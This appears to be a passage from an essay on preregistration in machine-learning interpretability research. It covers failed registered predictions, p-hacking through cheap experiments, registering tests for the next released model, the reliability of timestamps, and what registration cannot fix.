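Mahale used their measure of agreement and got a different answer. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, but chance alone would produce 59.7%, given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1, was 0.015, and it was no higher than 0.047 at any circuit size.

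The two results conflict less than they appear to, partly because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the input, while Mahale kept the task fixed and changed the method. Mahale's sample also includes circuits with an average accuracy of 51% at the low end, and there is no reason to expect circuits that perform near chance to agree. At the high end, accuracy reached 95% and raw agreement 92%, but kappa stayed low because the circuits failed on different prompts, which could happen even if they shared a working core. So the kappa values are good evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable in every respect, but weaker evidence that the accurate ones use different mechanisms. Testing the connections from one setting on the circuits from another, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did across bands, would help settle whether the mechanisms differ.

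### Predictions that failed

A registration is most useful to readers when the result goes against it. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, measured how much the activation space of Gemma-2-2B twists. The measure was holonomy, the rotation that a pair of reference directions picks up when carried around a small closed loop, divided by the loop's area. Richards predicted higher holonomy in planes spanned by the directions of two active SAE latents than in planes spanned by those of one active and one inactive latent. If the prediction held, the twist might show where in the space meaning is concentrated.

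The registration set a minimum effect of 25% and assigned a verdict to every possible position of the confidence interval. At 390 points in the space, planes with two active latents had about 26% less holonomy, with a confidence interval from 14% to 36% less. Without the registration, a researcher could have written a paper claiming from this result that meaning smooths out the space, and readers would not have known that the theory had first predicted the opposite.

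Richards calls the reduction material, which is a little generous. The equivalent of the registered threshold in the opposite direction is a reduction of 20%, and the interval includes smaller reductions. By the standard Richards applied to the prediction, the claim of a material reduction would be inconclusive, although the direction of the effect is clear.

A second registered prediction was about the order of three kinds of plane, the third spanned by random directions. The verdict was "undefined" because the random planes couldn't be matched with the others on a measure of size. One planned check couldn't be run because it needed a stable covariance estimate in 2,304 dimensions from only 390 points. That problem was foreseeable before the freeze, so a detailed plan can still be infeasible. After the freeze, Richards found that distortion in the measuring procedure accounted for 40% of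 the variation in the main difference. He reports this as exploratory and leaves the cause of the reversal open.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied a small language model that learns during training to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later goes back to "he", although the evidence for "she" is still in its training data. Of the 42 predictions they registered, 22 succeeded, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored, and they published all of these outcomes. They had also registered seven results that would count heavily against parts of their account, and two of these occurred.

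The predictions that could not be scored show why researchers must set exclusion rules before seeing the results. In one experiment, the researchers changed training text to contradict the rule being studied, and required in advance that the edit leave unrelated abilities intact. A medium-sized edit damaged two of these abilities in two of three runs, so they discarded its result, which would otherwise have counted as a success. Their theory of how much evidence a rule needs to survive made two ranking predictions, and both failed. A reader who saw only the successes would think the boundary between rules that survive and rules that disappear was much better understood than it is.

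### Running the experiment first

An obvious objection is that registration means little when researchers can so easily run the experiments first. A researcher with a downloaded model can try fifty latents in a morning and then register the one that worked, whereas nobody can secretly treat a thousand patients before registering a drug trial. Vaccaro considers the combination of low cost and many choices the main danger in experiments on AI agents. In a simulation, the measured effect of an irrelevant number on a model's estimates ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative across 2,430 combinations of settings.

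Requiring researchers to disclose their pilot runs helps honest ones but does little against anyone willing to lie. Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet is a better protection. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that a researcher develop her procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the test on the first qualifying model released. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release, and it has to specify what happens if the model gives too many invalid answers.

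They tried this on two classification tasks with known answers. In one, a language model labelled peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI, so any substantial share of "AI" labels was an error. In the other, the model judged which of two days of food logs had fewer calories, and it should have chosen the second day half the time. They ran eleven configurations on 20 models and looked for false effects of at least 3 percentage points. When a configuration produced one, the effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the food logs. They also registered their own experiment. Of seven configurations that produced a false effect on the preceding model, six failed to do so on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying release.

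The food result is only weak evidence about models. With 100 pairs of days, chance alone would put the second day at 53% or more about 31% of the time. In the data, configurations that reached 53% on one model reached it again on the next in 27% of cases, barely above the 24% rate for all valid runs. Most of these false effects were probably luck, and fresh food logs might have exposed them just as well as a new model did. The reviews are better evidence that some configurations have persistent effects, since the corresponding rates were 26% and 12%. Whatever the cause of the false effects, the protocol blocked most of them, and someone registering on a random day would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model.

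Applying this protocol to interpretability takes some care, because latent 2,817 in one network is unrelated to latent 2,817 in another. The researcher would have to register how she will train the new SAE and how she will pick a latent from it. She would also need a model whose weights are public. If the new network had no latent for obligation, the result would count against the general claim that such latents form, but wouldn't refute her label for the first network. If she only cares about the first network, she could instead register a test on documents published in the following month.

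### Who can check the record

Registrations also differ in how easily an outsider can verify that they predate the results. Most of the studies here used Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Git takes its dates from the researcher's computer, and the owner of a repository can rewrite its history before making it public. An independent registry is harder to manipulate. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out that registrations on AsPredicted, one such registry, have unambiguous timestamps and can never be modified.

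In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) acknowledges that a Git timestamp is "a record, not a gate", meaning that it records a registration but doesn't enforce one. An AI agent tested whether ideas from physics could help shrink language models, and committed its predictions to a public repository. The first two registration files have the same date as the experiments they cover, which ran that evening, and one of those experiments took about eight minutes. Lu had also designed a program to block publication if a registration was missing or late, but he later discovered that it wasn't connected and found no evidence that it ever had been.

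| Study | Evidence of the date | What a reader still has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thomas and colleagues | AsPredicted entry six days before the test model's release | That they had no early access to the model |
| Mahale | Tagged Git commit in a public repository | That the date is genuine and the grid hadn't already run |
| Richards | Public Git history and an archived copy at Zenodo | The order of events, since the archived copy holds both plan and results |
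| Li and Sreedhar | Tagged document with dated amendments | That nobody had read the relevant results |
| Lu | Git files dated the same day as the first experiments | The order of events within that day |

None of this suggests that any of these researchers cheated. Failed predictions are also some evidence of honesty, since someone backdating a plan would be unlikely to choose one that failed. Li and Sreedhar trained three more models for a registered replication and say they have never looked at the results. If they registered the predictions now, the replication would be much easier to verify than the original study.

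A genuine timestamp doesn't stop someone from registering many hypotheses and publishing the one that works. With a 5% false-positive rate, fourteen independent registrations of false hypotheses give a better than even chance of at least one success. AsPredicted makes this harder by flagging very similar registrations and linking those for similar studies made within days of each other. Researchers can also publish a complete list of their registrations. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a study of how training choices affect what models learn, reports eight registrations on file, six with results and two not yet run. Lu counts 18 concluded studies in his catalogue, 17 of them negative.

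A genuine registration can still be too vague or too late. Collins, in *the preregistration halo*, cites a review of the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials, which found that only half of the trials were registered before the intervention began and that most registrations lacked detail. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration makes it harder to manipulate an analysis, but objects that it does not change the incentives in science. The objection is correct and is a reason to want other reforms as well, but a researcher with bad incentives can do less damage when the threshold is fixed than when they can choose it freely.

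Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that preregistration doesn't help readers judge the severity of a test if researchers may deviate from their plans. A severe test is, roughly, one that a false claim would probably fail. Deviations are common, but a plan lets readers detect them, even if it can't establish whether they were reasonable. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered a correction for multiple tests, but its analysis code left the correction out. The paper reports the omission, applies the correction to the registered set of tests and finds that no verdict changes. Without the plan, readers wouldn't have known that a correction was missing or which tests it should cover.

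Someone has to compare the registered plan with the published paper, and at present no one is responsible for doing so. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for guidelines that the field would develop through continuous collaborative reviewing. This comparison would be a natural part of such reviews.

### Room for exploration

Preregistration limits only what researchers may call a test, so they can still explore. Some researchers worry that it will discourage exploration, and it would if journals treated unregistered findings as worthless. In *Means to valuable exploration*, Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues argue that the real problem is hidden exploration, because results seem to confirm a claim when the paper leaves out the steps that led to it. They want researchers to explore openly and journals to make room for such work.

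*Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of whether small coding models can learn to repair their own errors, allows an effect seen during exploration to be registered as a hypothesis only once. The researchers then test the hypothesis with new random seeds and newly generated outputs. Without the limit, they could register the same effect repeatedly until it passed, which would again be choosing the best of many tries.

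Researchers can also add to a plan while a study is under way. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) registered a set of interventions on Mamba-2, a language model that carries information forward in an internal state instead of using attention. The researchers added two experiments as dated amendments before running them. During revision they added four controls and labelled them post hoc, so readers can give the controls less weight without ignoring them.

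### What a registration cannot repair

Fixing a plan in advance also fixes any mistakes in it. In one of Lu's studies, a registered check compared measurements from two experiments and passed with a correlation of 0.52. It later emerged that, on average, 84% of the positions in one set of measurements were padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length. Without the padding, the correlation fell to 0.05, so the original result was an artefact even though the registered prediction, threshold and date were all in order.

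A poor metric causes the same problem even without a bug. Suppose a researcher registers that the latents of her SAE will have an average label score of at least 0.85. Korznikov and colleagues tested an SAE whose directions had to stay close to random starting points, and it scored about 0.87, so her prediction could come true even if training had not found the right directions. Also registering a comparison with such an SAE would fix this, but she would have to think of that comparison herself.

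Preregistration also can't separate features that the data don't separate. If a researcher registered the label "citations" for the neuron that also responds to Korean text, her prediction would hold on every new physics paper, but the label would still omit the Korean text. In the pentagon example, she could register in advance whether to read the ambiguous activation vector as features 1 and 3 or as a weak feature 2. That would stop her from choosing after she has seen the output, but it wouldn't make the reading correct.

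If several explanations fit, each can pass its own registered test. In the earlier network with redundant neurons A and B, one researcher could register that the output will survive switching off B, and another that it will survive switching off A. Both predictions would succeed. To decide between their explanations, the researchers would have to jointly register an experiment for which the explanations predict different results.
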